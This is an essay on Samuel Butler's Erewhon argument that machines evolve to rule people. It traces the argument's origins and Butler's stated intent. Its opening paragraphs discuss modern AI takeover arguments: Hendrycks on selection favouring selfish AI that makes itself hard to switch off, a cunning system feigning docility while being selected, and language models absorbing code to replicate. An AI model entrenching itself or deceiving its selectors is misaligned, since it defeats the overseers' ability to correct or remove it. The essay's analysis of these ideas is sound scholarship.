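In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI systems over people. He wrote that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions because they differ, developers carry features over from one to the next, and some spread more than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. By "selfish" he meant behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Cooperation can evolve through kinship or an exchange of favours, but Hendrycks did not expect such circumstances to hold between people and far more capable machines. He argued that companies and governments would adopt the most effective systems to beat their rivals, and would hand those systems more and more decisions.

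One of his examples resembles the pumps. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is entangled in its owner's daily work, the entangled one is likely to last longer. People would select for dependence directly, even without a covariance, because they find it inconvenient to remove what they depend on. In the illustration, the selection gradient for dependence would then be positive, and dependence would rise by more than 0.2 per generation.

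Boudry and Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine?* largely as a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that the rest of his argument follows. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between natural selection and breeding because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution happens either way, but insist that the distinction is crucial to which traits evolve. Many dog breeders have selected for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks them or keep it from breeding. People likewise decide which AI systems to build, release or scrap. GPT-4, as they put it, did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild against other language models. They expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

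They do not claim that domestication makes a system safe. Some breeders have selected dogs for aggression, and an army could do the same with weapons. They also consider whether a cunning system might pretend to be docile while people are selecting it. They answer that a system with a reason to deceive its breeders must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arose. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, since the question was whether selection would produce selfishness, but they acknowledge that it does not protect against a system that became selfish in some other way.

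They argue that competition need not make technology more dangerous, and give aviation as an example. Airlines compete on safety, regulators insist on it, and a bad accident can ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The example is a good reply to Hendrycks but a weak one to Butler. Passengers can choose an airline with fewer crashes, but hardly anyone chooses one to make the world less dependent on flying. Safer aircraft encouraged people and businesses to rely on flying more.

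Boudry and Friederich mention Butler's letter as an early prediction that machines would take over, and they criticise many such predictions for treating evolution as progress towards perfection. That criticism could apply to the letter, since Butler asks who will be man's "successor in the supremacy of the earth" and trusts nature never to err. Their main argument hardly applies to him, though, because it answers the claim that AI systems would become selfish through competition in the wild, while Butler describes machines that people breed for their own use. Butler's machines are domesticated in the sense Boudry and Friederich adopt, because people control their reproduction. They regard this human labour as control, while the treatise writer regards it as service to the machines, like a bee's service to the clover it pollinates.

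In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry finds it strange that people worried about AI have paid so little attention to natural selection, since it is proven to produce selfish creatures and would work as well in computers as in flesh. He considers it a better reason for concern than the more common argument that a system with almost any goal will try to survive and gain power, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motives are connected.

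In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the same danger in a paper for *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Evolvable AI* considers systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could evolve. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to a press release by HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, the researchers warn that such AI could inherit traits acquired during use and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. The technology site Stuff adds that a language model might identify the abilities it needs to replicate, then find the code for them and take it in, much as bacteria take in genes.

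Boudry and Friederich regard design and borrowing as reasons to think that AI evolves in a less Darwinian way, whereas Müller and his colleagues think they could make it evolve alarmingly fast. Both can be right, because being less like natural selection can make a process faster. Butler had already made this point when he called human selection more prompt. The blog prior probability, in *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, lists a July reply by Boudry in the same journal titled "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". The words "not yet" allow for the danger that he and Friederich had already conceded, that AI systems might one day copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money.

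The two sides also agree that the remedy is to keep humans in control of how AI systems reproduce. The HUN-REN release says that this control must be centralised, "absolute and complete". Such control would be a good defence against AI that spreads by itself, and it would have saved the people in Dick's story. But the mine owners and pump makers already controlled which pumps were copied, and their dependence grew because of what they chose.

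## How Butler's machines come to rule, and the ban that answers them

The treatise writer's account of selection seems to work against his own forecast. If people keep and copy only the machines that serve them, machines should become better and better servants. He raises this objection himself in chapter 24, where objectors tell him that however well machines may one day hear and speak, they will do so for our advantage, not their own. The objectors add that people will let any machine die out once it fails to give the service they expect. They see the steam engine as only a more economical kind of horse, and they argue that since machines owe everything to their usefulness, they must always rank below us.

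Butler's treatise writer accepts that machines survive only by being useful, but he denies that this keeps them subordinate. He argues that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", because people arrange their lives around whatever serves them well, until they can no longer refuse to look after it.

### From dependence to rule

He asks his readers to imagine all machines vanishing at once, together with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics. He counts every knife, lever and rag of clothing as a machine, so people would be left naked, as if on a desert island. He thinks nearly everyone would be dead in six weeks, and that within a year or two the few survivors would become "worse than monkeys".

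Dependence on machines does not by itself show that machines rule. People depended on knives and clothes for thousands of years before anyone built an engine, and those things did not control them. A shepherd would be ruined without his sheep, but he decides when to shear them. The treatise writer himself concludes only that people cannot do away with machinery altogether and should destroy as much of it as they can spare.

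People and machines also depend on each other. In the 1863 letter, Butler imagines that every animal in Great Britain except man dies while a catastrophe cuts off foreign trade. Many people would starve, and he says that machines would be at least as badly off if mankind disappeared. If depending on someone made you their servant, people and machines would be each other's servants.

The treatise writer's better argument concerns reward and punishment. He says machines "serve that they may rule". They bear a man no malice for scrapping a whole race of them, provided he replaces it with a better one, and they reward him well. But he angers them if he neglects them, uses inferior ones, invents too little, or destroys them without replacing them.

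The looms "rule" in the sense that a weaver prospers by doing whatever spreads better looms and suffers for doing anything else, just as he would if somebody were giving him orders. This doesn't require looms to have feelings, because competition rewards and punishes the weaver, as it does the rival mill owners.

This also explains why people and machines depend on each other but not on equal terms. An owner can do what he likes with his own engines, but he has almost no power over whether his trade uses engines, because his competitors will keep theirs. People could refuse to serve machines only if they all refused together. A stoker without work also goes hungry, while an idle engine, as far as anyone can tell, loses nothing it minds losing.

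The treatise writer is particularly alarmed that machines have recently begun to burn their own fuel. A spade, he points out, gets its power from the food eaten by the man who digs with it, and a plough from the food eaten by the horse, but a steam engine consumes its fuel directly. The amount of digging that spades could do depended on how many people there were to dig and how soon they tired. An engine works for as long as somebody brings it coal, so people now supply their machines with fuel instead of powering them themselves.

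The treatise writer sees no reason to look down on engines for needing a supply of coal, because people do not originate energy either. He cites an unnamed man of science who found that all the work and heat an animal produces in its life, plus the heat from burning its body afterwards, equal what one would get by burning its food.

He then describes how machines are fed. The stoker cooks for his engine, and colliers, coal merchants, coal-train drivers and coal ships keep him supplied. He suspects that more people now tend machines than tend other people, and he jokes that machines eat "by mannery", as we make things by machinery.

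He gives no figures, and the comparison isn't quite fair. A collier who digs coal for a cotton mill helps to clothe people, so he tends them as well as engines. But engines determine much about how people work. If a furnace has to burn all night, somebody has to sit up with it, and the treatise writer is thinking of men who tend machines day and night for their whole lives.

Machines also do not have to surpass people at everything to rule them. Calculating engines never drop a figure, he says, and are alert when a man is tired, so people turn to a machine wherever they need precision. He allows that people may remain better at some things, but mankind has surpassed the other animals on the whole even though birds are better at flying, horses are stronger, ants and bees are better organised, and dogs are better at self-sacrifice. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that some remaining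 human skill will keep us in charge, since people keep horses because they are strong.

### Kept like horses and dogs

Writing as Cellarius, Butler says in the letter that people will become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to people. They will survive and even improve, and will probably be better off than in their present wild state. The machines will be free of jealousy, avarice and guilt. Patient slaves will feed them, and physicians who understand their constitutions will mend them. Even death will hardly affect them, since no machine wears out in every part at once.

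In the novel, Butler gives this forecast to people who disagree with the treatise writer and are content with what is coming. They argue that the machines will rule us "with a rod of iron" but will not eat us, and will treat us kindly because they will need us to help breed and educate their young, gather their food, nurse them when they are sick, and bury their dead or reuse the parts in new machines.

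These contented people expect the change to take ten thousand years, or ten times as long, which is too slow to offend anyone's pride. They think the wishes of people and machines will never clash badly enough to cause "an encounter" between them. The machines will always fight one another, with people conducting the fight for them, as rival mill owners do. A few passionate people may curse their fate at not being born steam engines, but most will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing more cheaply.

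An invented rate illustrates how slow the process is. Suppose each generation hands over to machines 1 per cent of the decisions it still makes for itself. Over a century, or four generations, people would give up about 4 per cent of their decisions, and might well not notice. After ten thousand years, or about 400 generations, they would be making less than 2 per cent of the decisions their ancestors made.

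The treatise writer disputes almost none of this, and he and his opponents disagree mainly about whether people should mind. He has spoken of "imperceptible approaches", and he expects that people will one day rank at least as far below the machines as the beasts of the field rank below us. He is more impressed than his opponents by the speed of mechanical progress, but he too thinks in periods of twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years.

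People would lose control without losing a fight or signing a surrender. A well-kept horse may eat better and live longer than a wild one, but it does not decide where it goes, what work it does or whether it breeds. People would still make many choices, such as which engine to buy, but they could no longer choose another way of life, because their food, work and population size would all depend on this one. If the forecast is right, most of them would also be better fed, better clothed and more secure than before.

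Butler undermines this comfort as he offers it. The contented people say that we are kind to our domestic animals and that by eating meat we have made animals happier, but this is the farmer's opinion, not the animals'. They add that slaves are tolerably happy if they have good masters. American slaveholders had said much the same, and Butler published the line seven years after the United States abolished slavery.

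The forecast also depends on a condition that its supporters mention in passing. They see no need to worry about man's happiness "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". The treatise writer's own predictions threaten this condition, since he expects machines to hear one day without the driver's ears, and their reproduction to become simpler and better organised. Each task that machines take over gives them one less reason to keep people. The horse is a worrying precedent. The treatise writer's objectors called the steam engine a more economical kind of horse, and in the twentieth century, when tractors and lorries could do the work more cheaply, farmers and carriers stopped breeding most of their working horses.

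The treatise writer doesn't use this argument against his opponents, though he could have. He calls the future they accept dishonourable and relies on his horror at the idea of anything surpassing mankind, which good treatment would not lessen. He complains that machines have exploited people's preference for material over spiritual interests, but never says what the spiritual interests are or how steam engines harm them. He therefore offers no argument to someone who cares only whether people will be fed, clothed and content. His case depends on self-government being worth something beyond the comfort it brings. He is certain that it is, and assumes that most of his countrymen will feel the same.

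### Why people cannot simply stop

The treatise writer does not think people could shut off their engines if they changed their minds, because their population has grown in reliance on steam. He compares the sudden loss of steam to a doubling of the population. Butler's English readers would have found this comparison realistic, since the census counted about 10.5 million people in Great Britain in 1801 and nearly 21 million in 1851, though steam was only one of the causes. In his talk of May 1951, Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but a population that depends on its engines would also cut off its own food supply by doing so.

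Rebelling also gets harder with time, because more machines support more people, who then need the machines. The treatise writer admits that rebelling now would cause "infinite suffering", but argues that rebelling later would cause more. Warnings like this are easiest to act on early, when there is least evidence for them, and harder to act on by the time the evidence is good.

He considers only a sudden withdrawal, but a slow one might avoid famine. Suppose a country had to halve its population to live without steam, and did so by having fewer children. If numbers fell by 1 per cent a year, this would take about 69 years. People would have to give up their engines at the same pace, although anyone who secretly kept his would grow rich. The law would have to hold for two or three generations, binding people who were born after it passed and had never seen the danger it was meant to prevent.

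In the letter Butler uses the same difficulty more boldly. He demands immediate "war to the death" against every machine of every sort and a return to the primeval condition of the human race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he answers that the impossibility proves that the mischief is already done, that servitude has begun in earnest, and that people are not only enslaved but "absolutely acquiescent" in it.

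No reply could count against Butler's argument, which is a reason to distrust it. If people destroy their machines, they have taken his advice, and if they refuse, their refusal is taken as proof that machines control them. But a man who refuses to throw away his spade is not necessarily its slave, since he may keep it because he needs it to grow food.

But the argument contains a useful test of control. People control something only if they could stop it and bear the consequences. Nobody has passed this test for machinery as a whole since the Stone Age, so we learn nothing about steam by applying it that broadly. The test is more informative when people apply it to one kind of machine or to the next invention. A mill town could probably manage without the newest loom, but it might not manage without coal. The treatise writer's proposal is closer to this narrower test, because he doesn't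 ask anyone to give up spades.

### The ban

The treatise writer wants his countrymen to immediately stop all mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years. He would prefer five hundred but accepts three hundred as a compromise, and warns that anything less will be insufficient. The Erewhonians settled on 271 years after wrangling for several years over a certain kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, which was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled that it was dangerous, and the 271-year limit was just long enough to include it.

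They also made invention a crime. The law treats anyone who improves a machine as suffering from typhus fever, one of the worst offences in a country that punishes people for being ill. The narrator, who arrives with a watch in his pocket, learns from his language teacher that owning it is almost as serious. The authorities take the watch for a museum and let him off because hardly anyone breaks this law any more and they admire his fair hair.

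The ban on new inventions matters more than the destruction of old ones, because the treatise writer fears only how fast machines are changing. Machines evolve through human choice, which needs new variants to choose from and existing machines to copy. The Erewhonians' plan is well designed to stop this evolution, because it forbade new variants and destroyed the most advanced of the machines that people would have copied.

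The age limit is much cruder. By the treatise writer's account, the dangerous machines are those that burn their own fuel, regulate themselves and make people unable to do without them. A machine's age is a poor guide to any of these traits. The one advantage of a date is that a court can apply it without deciding what a mangle might turn into, but the Erewhonians lost that advantage by arguing about the mangle before they settled on the date.

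Banning the machines brought the misery the treatise writer had predicted. A reaction against the ban nearly succeeded, and machinists and anti-machinists fought for many years in the civil war that is supposed to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won and treated their opponents so severely that no opposition remained.

The anti-machinists won with the help of machines. The university's Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion had insisted that they use every known improvement in the art of war, and people invented several new weapons during the struggle. This is a joke about professors, but it also supports the treatise writer's claim about competition, because a party trying to abolish machinery had to use the best machinery available or lose to people who would.

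Afterwards the victors wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. But about two hundred years before the narrator's visit, when passions had cooled, scholars began to collect the surviving fragments and wrote countless treatises on what each one had done. They studied the fragments as an English antiquary studies flint arrowheads, and only a lunatic would have thought of building such machines again.

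So the ban lasted through custom, not because people had forgotten how to make engines. Geography probably helped. Erewhon lies hidden behind mountains, and as far as the narrator learns, no neighbour with steam engines ever undersold or invaded it. Victorian England had no such protection. If it had given up steam, it would have had to trade with countries that still used it, and perhaps fight them. The treatise writer never discusses this problem, though it follows from his argument about rival owners.

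The narrator finds the country about as advanced as Europe in the twelfth or thirteenth century. People shoot with crossbows and cross large rivers by ferry, and part of the road to the capital runs along an old railway. Yet the land is highly cultivated, the people are cheerful and unusually healthy, and even the poorest are well dressed. This is some evidence that people can live well without engines, and that the contented party was wrong to think only machines could give them a better life. The evidence is not very strong, because Erewhon imprisons sick people, so the narrator sees fewer of them.

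The narrator thinks the Erewhonians harmed themselves by banning machinery. He considers them gullible and too ready to give up common sense for logic whenever a learned man appears. But he doesn't say which step of the argument against machines was wrong.

In Butler's sequel, written nearly thirty years later, the king has the laws against machinery repealed because he expects a freer use of machines to develop the country's resources, and the queen badly wants a watch. These motives, gain and comfort, are the two that the treatise writer had most feared. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) also has a revolt against thinking machines in its distant past, the "Butlerian Jihad", and many readers take the name as a tribute to Samuel Butler.

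### Machines as limbs

Before the ban, one Erewhonian made a serious attempt to answer the treatise. He argued that machines are extra limbs rather than a rival race. If he is right, people have no more reason to fear being ruled by machines than by their own legs. Other animals keep all their limbs attached to their bodies, he said, while people leave many of theirs lying about, some of them hundreds of miles away. When a man digs with a spade, the shaft lengthens the bone of his forearm and the iron plate is a new kind of hand. A train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people may own at once. He called man "a machinate mammal", meaning a mammal equipped with machines.

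Butler had already published this reply in New Zealand, in an article called *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly "drunken night-thoughts"), which *The Press* printed on 29 July 1865. The speaker admits to a glass of hot whisky and water and leaves readers to judge how much of what follows is true. He calls it a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper", who had treated machines as living things and predicted their triumph over mankind. That correspondent was Butler himself, signing as Cellarius. He had also argued with himself in print earlier, over Darwin.

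The article also explains the rapid machine progress that frightens the treatise writer as the growth of people themselves. A wise monkey learned to carry a stick, and other monkeys copied him. The stick helped them walk upright, and they later found that it could serve as a lever. A bee has no hands and has never learned to add to her own body, so her society hardly changes from one century to the next. Human beings keep adding limbs, in the form of tools and machines, so their powers and way of life keep changing.

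The two sides agree about most of the facts. The speaker in the *Press* article says that we are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship", because the tools of our time shape us as much as our parents do. The treatise writer agrees, and even says that machines made man's soul. He also says that an astronomer can learn about the moon only by attaching a telescope to himself and making it part of his identity, which is nearly the same as calling it a limb.

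In the treatise, people live inside a larger mechanical body, while in the reply machines are part of the human body. The treatise writer describes looking down on a crowded city from a high place and seeing people move through the streets like corpuscles through veins, with the railway stations as jaws that let them into the town's heart. He wonders whether man might become a parasite on the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

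The choice of picture makes little difference to the argument about dependence. A man who loses enough of his organs dies, so the claim about extinction in six weeks is no weaker. Competition also remains, since someone who doesn't grow the latest limb still falls behind those who do.

The reply works best for spades and umbrellas, which do what their owner wants, and badly for the train, which goes where the railway company sends it, whatever a passenger prefers. The stoker makes the train move but has no say in where it goes and may not be able to afford a ticket, so it is hard to see how the train is his foot.

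The writer of the reply gives the unpleasant answer that machines belong to those who can pay for them, so the rich have more limbs and are more highly organised, and only millionaires have a full set of limbs. He says that matter sticks to the souls of the poor like treacle to a fly's wings, and that the poor respect the rich as a dog venerates a man. He proposed classifying people by horse-power, meaning the force their money could set in motion, and the Erewhonians took up the idea. The narrator's host in the capital, the embezzler Mr Nosnibor, is a man of "at least 500,000 horse-power".

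In the letter all mankind become dogs to the machines, while in the reply the poor are already dogs to the rich. Neither writer considers that apparent rule by machines might be rule by their owners. The treatise writer counts mill owners and stokers alike as servants of the engine, though the owners take the profits. He could answer that the owners must also keep up with competitors or lose their mills, but they would still be much better paid than the stokers.

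The reply names only one serious danger in machinery, which is that machines will make men's powers so equal, and competition so mild, that people of "inferior physique" will survive and pass on their weakness. Eventually the whole body might wither into a useless remnant, like the knob on the narrator's pipe, and leave man as "an intelligent but passionless principle of mechanical action". The prediction of equal powers contradicts the reply's claim that machines make the rich far more powerful than the poor. The reply also treats any relief from hardship as a threat to the human race, and by that reasoning spectacles would be harmful because they help short-sighted people live longer.

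The reply writer's fear nevertheless brings him close to the treatise writer's conclusion. Both expect people to end as a small part of a large mechanical system, and the reply writer avoids calling this a defeat only because he calls the whole system man. His examples of limbs include umbrellas, false teeth and pocket-books, none of which does anything until somebody uses it. The treatise writer was worried about engines that burn their own fuel and control their own speed, and the reply writer doesn't say whether something that needs so little direction is still a limb. The Erewhonians decided that the treatise writer's argument was stronger.

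## What Butler meant by the argument

The Erewhonians believed the treatise and fought a civil war over it, but Butler's own view is less clear. Between 1863 and 1872 he published three versions of the case against machines and one article on the other side. He later gave two explanations of his purpose that don't quite agree.

### From letter to novel

When Butler wrote the 1863 letter, he had been defending Darwin in *The Press* for six months. On 20 December 1862 the paper published his dialogue on species, in which a speaker called F. explains natural selection to a reluctant friend, using the cats that settlers had brought to the colony. The friend objects that the theory ruins Christianity, and F. answers, "I believe in Christianity, and I believe in Darwin." This is the dialogue that Jones was looking for in 1912. It turned up that year in the newspaper's files and is the first piece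 in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), edited by his literary executor, R. A. Streatfeild.

In January 1863 a leading article compared revived theories of this sort to the tunes of a barrel-organ. Butler replied as A.M., and the argument ran in the paper until 22 June. The machine letter appeared on 13 June, signed Cellarius, Latin for a butler. In his last letter as A.M., on 22 June, Butler passed on a report that hybrid ducks in the Zoological Society's collection had bred for three or four generations, although most people thought such hybrids were sterile. He was thus arguing in earnest for Darwin's theory as A.M. while playing with it as Cellarius. This makes it unlikely that he meant the machine letter to discredit Darwin, but it doesn't show what he thought about machines.

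The letter reads like a joke. The list of troubles that machines will be spared borrows from Hamlet's "To be, or not to be". At the end, Cellarius offers his subject free of charge to the members of the Philosophical Society and promises to work on it himself "at some future and indefinite period".

Butler kept the promise. In 1865, back in London, he rewrote and enlarged the letter as "The Mechanical Creation", which the secularist G. J. Holyoake printed in his paper *The Reasoner* on 1 July. In the autumn of 1870 his friend F. N. Broome suggested that he expand his old articles and join them into a book. Butler recalled in the 1901 preface that he worked on it only on Sundays. Chapman and Hall turned it down in 1871 because their reader thought it a philosophical work that few people would want. The machine argument is the oldest part of the novel and one of the parts he rewrote most often.

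Cellarius speaks for himself, as "we", and declares that no person "of a truly philosophic mind" can doubt that machines will one day hold the real supremacy over the world. In *Erewhon* the forecast comes from a foreign scholar, through a translator, and the scholar has opponents who answer him. The scholar is also less sure of himself. Butler repeats Cellarius's passage about clocks and watches almost word for word, but the scholar then says that he fears no existing machine, whereas Cellarius thought that human slavery to machines had already begun.

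The treatise writer also classifies machines, which Cellarius had felt too ignorant to attempt. The classification is very long, and the narrator omits it as an untranslatable digression. Butler had found no more evidence in the meantime. Inventing a scholar who had it and a translator who could not pass it on made the argument look better supported, and made it harder to hold Butler responsible for it.

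### The article on the other side

Butler says in the 1901 preface that a second article, treating machines "from a different point of view", appeared in *The Press* shortly after the first, but that he had no copy of it. He says it was the basis of the pages at the end of chapter 25, where an Erewhonian replies that machines are extra limbs. In 1880 he had written that the two articles appeared a few days or weeks apart.

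"Lucubratio Ebria", the article about the stick-carrying monkey and the glass of whisky, makes this reply, but *The Press* printed it on 29 July 1865, two years after the first article. Another candidate is a letter of 15 September 1863 headed "From Our Mad Correspondent". The newspaper's editor pointed to it after Primrose (1960), in a letter titled *Butler and Mesopotamia*, asked whether anyone had traced the missing article. (Mesopotamia was Butler's sheep station.) The editor said that Professor Joseph Jones, in a new book on Butler in New Zealand, thought Butler had probably written it. It appeared three months after the first article, which is closer to Butler's recollection than two years. But the editor did not say what the mad correspondent argued, or whether he mentioned machines.

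The novel's wording suggests that the second article was "Lucubratio Ebria". Both the article and chapter 25 describe a train as a seven-leagued foot with five hundred owners and mention a memory that goes in a pocket-book. Butler can hardly have remembered such phrases for five years, so he probably had the article or a draft of it beside him, though he said in 1880 that he had lost his copy before he wrote the novel. His memory for dates was also unreliable. In October 1901, ten weeks after he signed the preface, he decided that an old letter from Darwin was probably from 1864, but Jones later showed from Butler's side of the correspondence that it was from 1865. Jones also identified "Lucubratio Ebria" as the second article when he introduced the 1923 edition of Butler's works, and he was almost certainly right. The September letter may be Butler's as well, but nothing in the novel depends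 on it.

Butler claimed in 1880 that he had soon seen the limits of the first view and left it "at once" for the view that machines are limbs. But a ship took two or three months to reach New Zealand, so for "Lucubratio Ebria" to appear when it did, he must have posted it to Christchurch in the spring of 1865, at about the time he was expanding the opposite case for *The Reasoner* in London. He was therefore developing both views at the same time, rather than moving from one to the other.

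He seems to have taken more trouble over the article about limbs. In a letter he sent with it, he admitted that he had written it on tea, without any whisky, and had considered almost every sentence. He also suspected that it would be better not to publish it.

### What Butler told Darwin

Some reviewers in 1872 took the machine chapters as an attack on Darwin. They thought Butler was arguing that if natural selection could explain animals, it could also turn steam engines into our masters, and that because this is absurd, there must be something wrong with natural selection.

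Butler was upset, and on 11 May, about six weeks after the novel came out, he wrote to Darwin to explain. The letter, which Jones printed in his memoir of Butler, is the most direct evidence of what Butler intended. He calls the idea that machines will supplant the human race a "previously absurd theory", and says he first developed it "for mere fun", because it amused him and might amuse others, "without a particle of serious meaning". He put it into *Erewhon* to show how easy it is to be plausible, and what absurd propositions a little ingenuity can defend once a writer departs from strict scientific method. His target was "Butler's *Analogy*", by the eighteenth-century theologian Joseph Butler.

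He gives three reasons for concealing this. The novel already contained as much religious heterodoxy as it could bear, and he did not dare add "another half ounce" in case it broke the camel's back. An explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and he was relying on its plausibility to help the book succeed. The argument was also funnier unexplained, because people think more for themselves about a puzzle. He compares this to advertisers who put up posters reading "Where's Eliza?"

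Darwin invited Butler to his house at Down, where Butler arrived on 19 May. On 30 May Butler wrote again to say that the preface to the second edition would make clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines". In that preface, dated 9 June, he says that few things would be more distasteful to him than any attempt to laugh at Darwin. He describes the chapters on machines as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and is surprised that no reviewer had seen which book they were aimed at, though he declines to name it. He also remarks, while excusing a mistake in his Latin, that the art of writing things that "sound right and yet be wrong" has made many reputations.

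Butler had an obvious motive for saying this in May 1872, since he admired Darwin and thought he might have offended him. But he kept the preface in the revised edition of 1901, nineteen years after Darwin's death, when he had spent more than twenty years attacking Darwin's theory. He said then that he was not particularly proud of the preface and that success had gone to his head when he wrote it, but he did not take back the explanation.

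The novel also supports Butler on Darwin. The treatise writer cannot bear the idea of nonhuman ancestors. Butler accepted it, and told Darwin that he was afraid of seeming to disbelieve things "which I believe most firmly". So Butler cannot have shared the treatise writer's last and strongest motive for destroying machines.

### The book by the other Butler

Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) was standard reading for generations of men entering the Church, the career Samuel's family had intended for him. In it, Joseph answered people who believed that God had made the world but rejected the Bible because of its difficulties. He argued that nature is full of similar difficulties, so anyone who accepts God as the author of nature cannot reject the Bible on that ground.

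He argued in the same way for a life after death. A worm turns into a fly, a bird breaks out of its shell, and a grown man lives very differently from a child in the womb. A life after death that differed from this one as much as this one differs from life in the womb would continue the pattern. He did not claim this as proof, but he held that probability is the guide of life, and that a prudent person will act on even a slight probability in a matter of great importance.

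The treatise writer reasons in much the same way when he argues from the earth's cooling that a new kind of mind could arise, and from a remote danger that engines should be destroyed. If Butler was telling Darwin the truth, he meant readers to notice that such reasoning can lead to a war over a mangle, and to become more suspicious of it when it is used to argue for heaven. Butler had already questioned the evidence for the Resurrection in an 1865 pamphlet, so Christian belief is a plausible target.

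By Butler's own account nobody recognised the parody, so it failed as one. His explanation also covers only part of the treatise. It fits the cinder, the potato and the clover well, since they are all analogies. But the mill owner who must buy the better engine, the stokers and colliers who keep it running, and the population that would starve without steam belong to arguments about what people do, which would be just as strong without any comparison between machines and animals. Butler may have included these arguments only to make the treatise plausible, but they are much better than a joke about bad reasoning required.

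### From machines to memory

Butler told the story differently in the second chapter of *Unconscious Memory* (1880), one of his books on evolution. He wrote that Darwin had left him wondering where the first living things came from, and whether life might be only very complicated mechanism. A kitten attacks a moving shoelace because it seems alive. A cat knows better, but will still spring on a clockwork mouse. Butler imagined improving the mouse until it responded suitably to every emergency, and asked whether we would then have to call it alive. Perhaps a man was such a toy, one that ran for seventy or eighty years. If so, machines could also become complicated enough to live, and from this he "drew the inference about machines becoming animate" and wrote the 1863 letter.

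He does not mention the *Analogy* as a target here, and the kitten and the mouse are hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the idea had no serious meaning. Each account suited him at the time, since in 1872 he was apologising to Darwin, and in 1880 he was quarrelling with him and wanted to show how his own theory had grown. But the two accounts agree about the machines coming to power. Butler says in 1880 that he had believed more in machines as limbs than in machines as living things, and that he thought it best to see them as limbs while he was writing *Erewhon*. He gave that view only a couple of pages, partly because "there was more amusement in the other view".

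After finishing *The Fair Haven*, Butler reversed his idea that machines are limbs we have made, and considered that our limbs might be machines we have made. He noticed that people already call a limb an organ, a word that comes from the Greek for a tool. He then had to explain how anybody could make an eye without knowing how. His answer was habit, because people do what they have practised for long enough without thinking about it. An embryo has never practised making eyes, but its ancestors have, so it can be acting from habit only if it and its ancestors are the same person.

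Samuel Butler found help with this in Joseph Butler's essay on personal identity, printed at the back of the *Analogy*, the book Samuel said he had been mocking in 1872. A man of eighty says that he is the same person as the baby he once was. By the same reasoning, Samuel thought, the baby is the same as the fertilised egg it grew from, and the egg can claim to be its parents, and so on back to the first living cell. He concluded that heredity is a form of memory. A chicken grows its eyes and bones in the shell because it has done so countless times before, he thought, and it remembers so well that it doesn't know it is remembering. He published the theory, with the argument about identity as one of its main steps, in *Life and Habit* at the end of 1877.

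The argument about identity is flawed because it implies that if you and your sister are each the same person as your mother, you are also the same person as each other. Butler needed only the weaker claim that something like memory passes from parent to child, but he could not explain how it did. Neill (2014), in *The Machinate Literary Animal*, describes how twentieth-century biologists dismissed inherited habits once Mendel's genetics had given them a mechanism that suited Darwin's theory. Neill thinks Butler's ideas are compatible in some ways with recent work on inheritance outside the genes, such as learned behaviour and environmental triggers that switch genes on or off, though these are very different from a chicken remembering how to make bones.

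The theory ended his loyalty to Darwin. In the autumn of 1877, with *Life and Habit* already in the press, Butler reread the *Origin* and was horrified to find Darwin saying that habit could not have produced most instincts. He went back to earlier evolutionists, including the French naturalist Lamarck and Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, whose claims he had treated with contempt as A.M. in 1863. He now objected that Darwin's variations arose by chance. He wanted them to answer a creature's own "sense of need", as an improvement to a machine answers its maker's needs. By 1880 he had reversed his 1863 analogy and was using machines to explain how animals develop, and the forecast that machines would rule played no part in this.

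### Whose opinion the chapters give

Butler may have taken the treatise more seriously than his disclaimers suggest. In 1901 he added a chapter in which an Erewhonian philosopher defends the rights of vegetables, arguing that plants, too, act from inherited memory. The conclusion is ridiculous because it would leave people nothing to eat, but Butler says in the preface that the theory behind it is his own and that he believes it "to be quite sound". He gave this philosopher one of his real opinions, so we cannot conclude that he rejected the treatise merely because an Erewhonian wrote it.

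Neill does not think either side speaks for Butler. The treatise writer holds that everything must happen as it does, yet his followers try to change the future by smashing engines. The writer who replies to him praises machines for raising mankind, then describes a world in which the poor revere the rich as animals revere their betters. Neill concludes that neither position "quite anchors the satire", and that Butler opposes both with common sense, meaning the habits of thought that people inherit.

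The first half of this is convincing. The second half relies partly on the narrator's remark that "reason uncorrected by instinct is as bad as instinct uncorrected by reason". That line closes the chapter on vegetables, which Butler added for the 1901 edition, long after he had worked out his theory of inherited memory. It is good evidence of how he saw Erewhon at sixty-five, but he did not yet have the theory when the book first appeared in 1872.

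Readers can easily confuse the speakers. At one point Neill credits the defender of machines with the treatise writer's passage about seeing the whole future laid out before us. Popular accounts make a larger mistake when they ignore the speakers and say that Butler predicted the rule of machines. The Marginalian, for example, credits him with prophesying artificial intelligence. The prediction belongs to Cellarius and the treatise writer. Butler called it absurd in private and specious in print, and when he later wrote about machines in his own name, he described them as limbs.

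The argument could be sound even if Butler meant it as a joke. Whether its claims about competition and dependence are true depends on the facts about owners and engines, whatever Butler thought of them. But a writer who cites the Book of the Machines cannot count Butler as a supporter of its conclusion. Turing did not, since he referred only to the way that *Erewhon* mentions and did not say that Butler expected it to happen.

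## What Turing knew of Butler and used before the 1951 lecture

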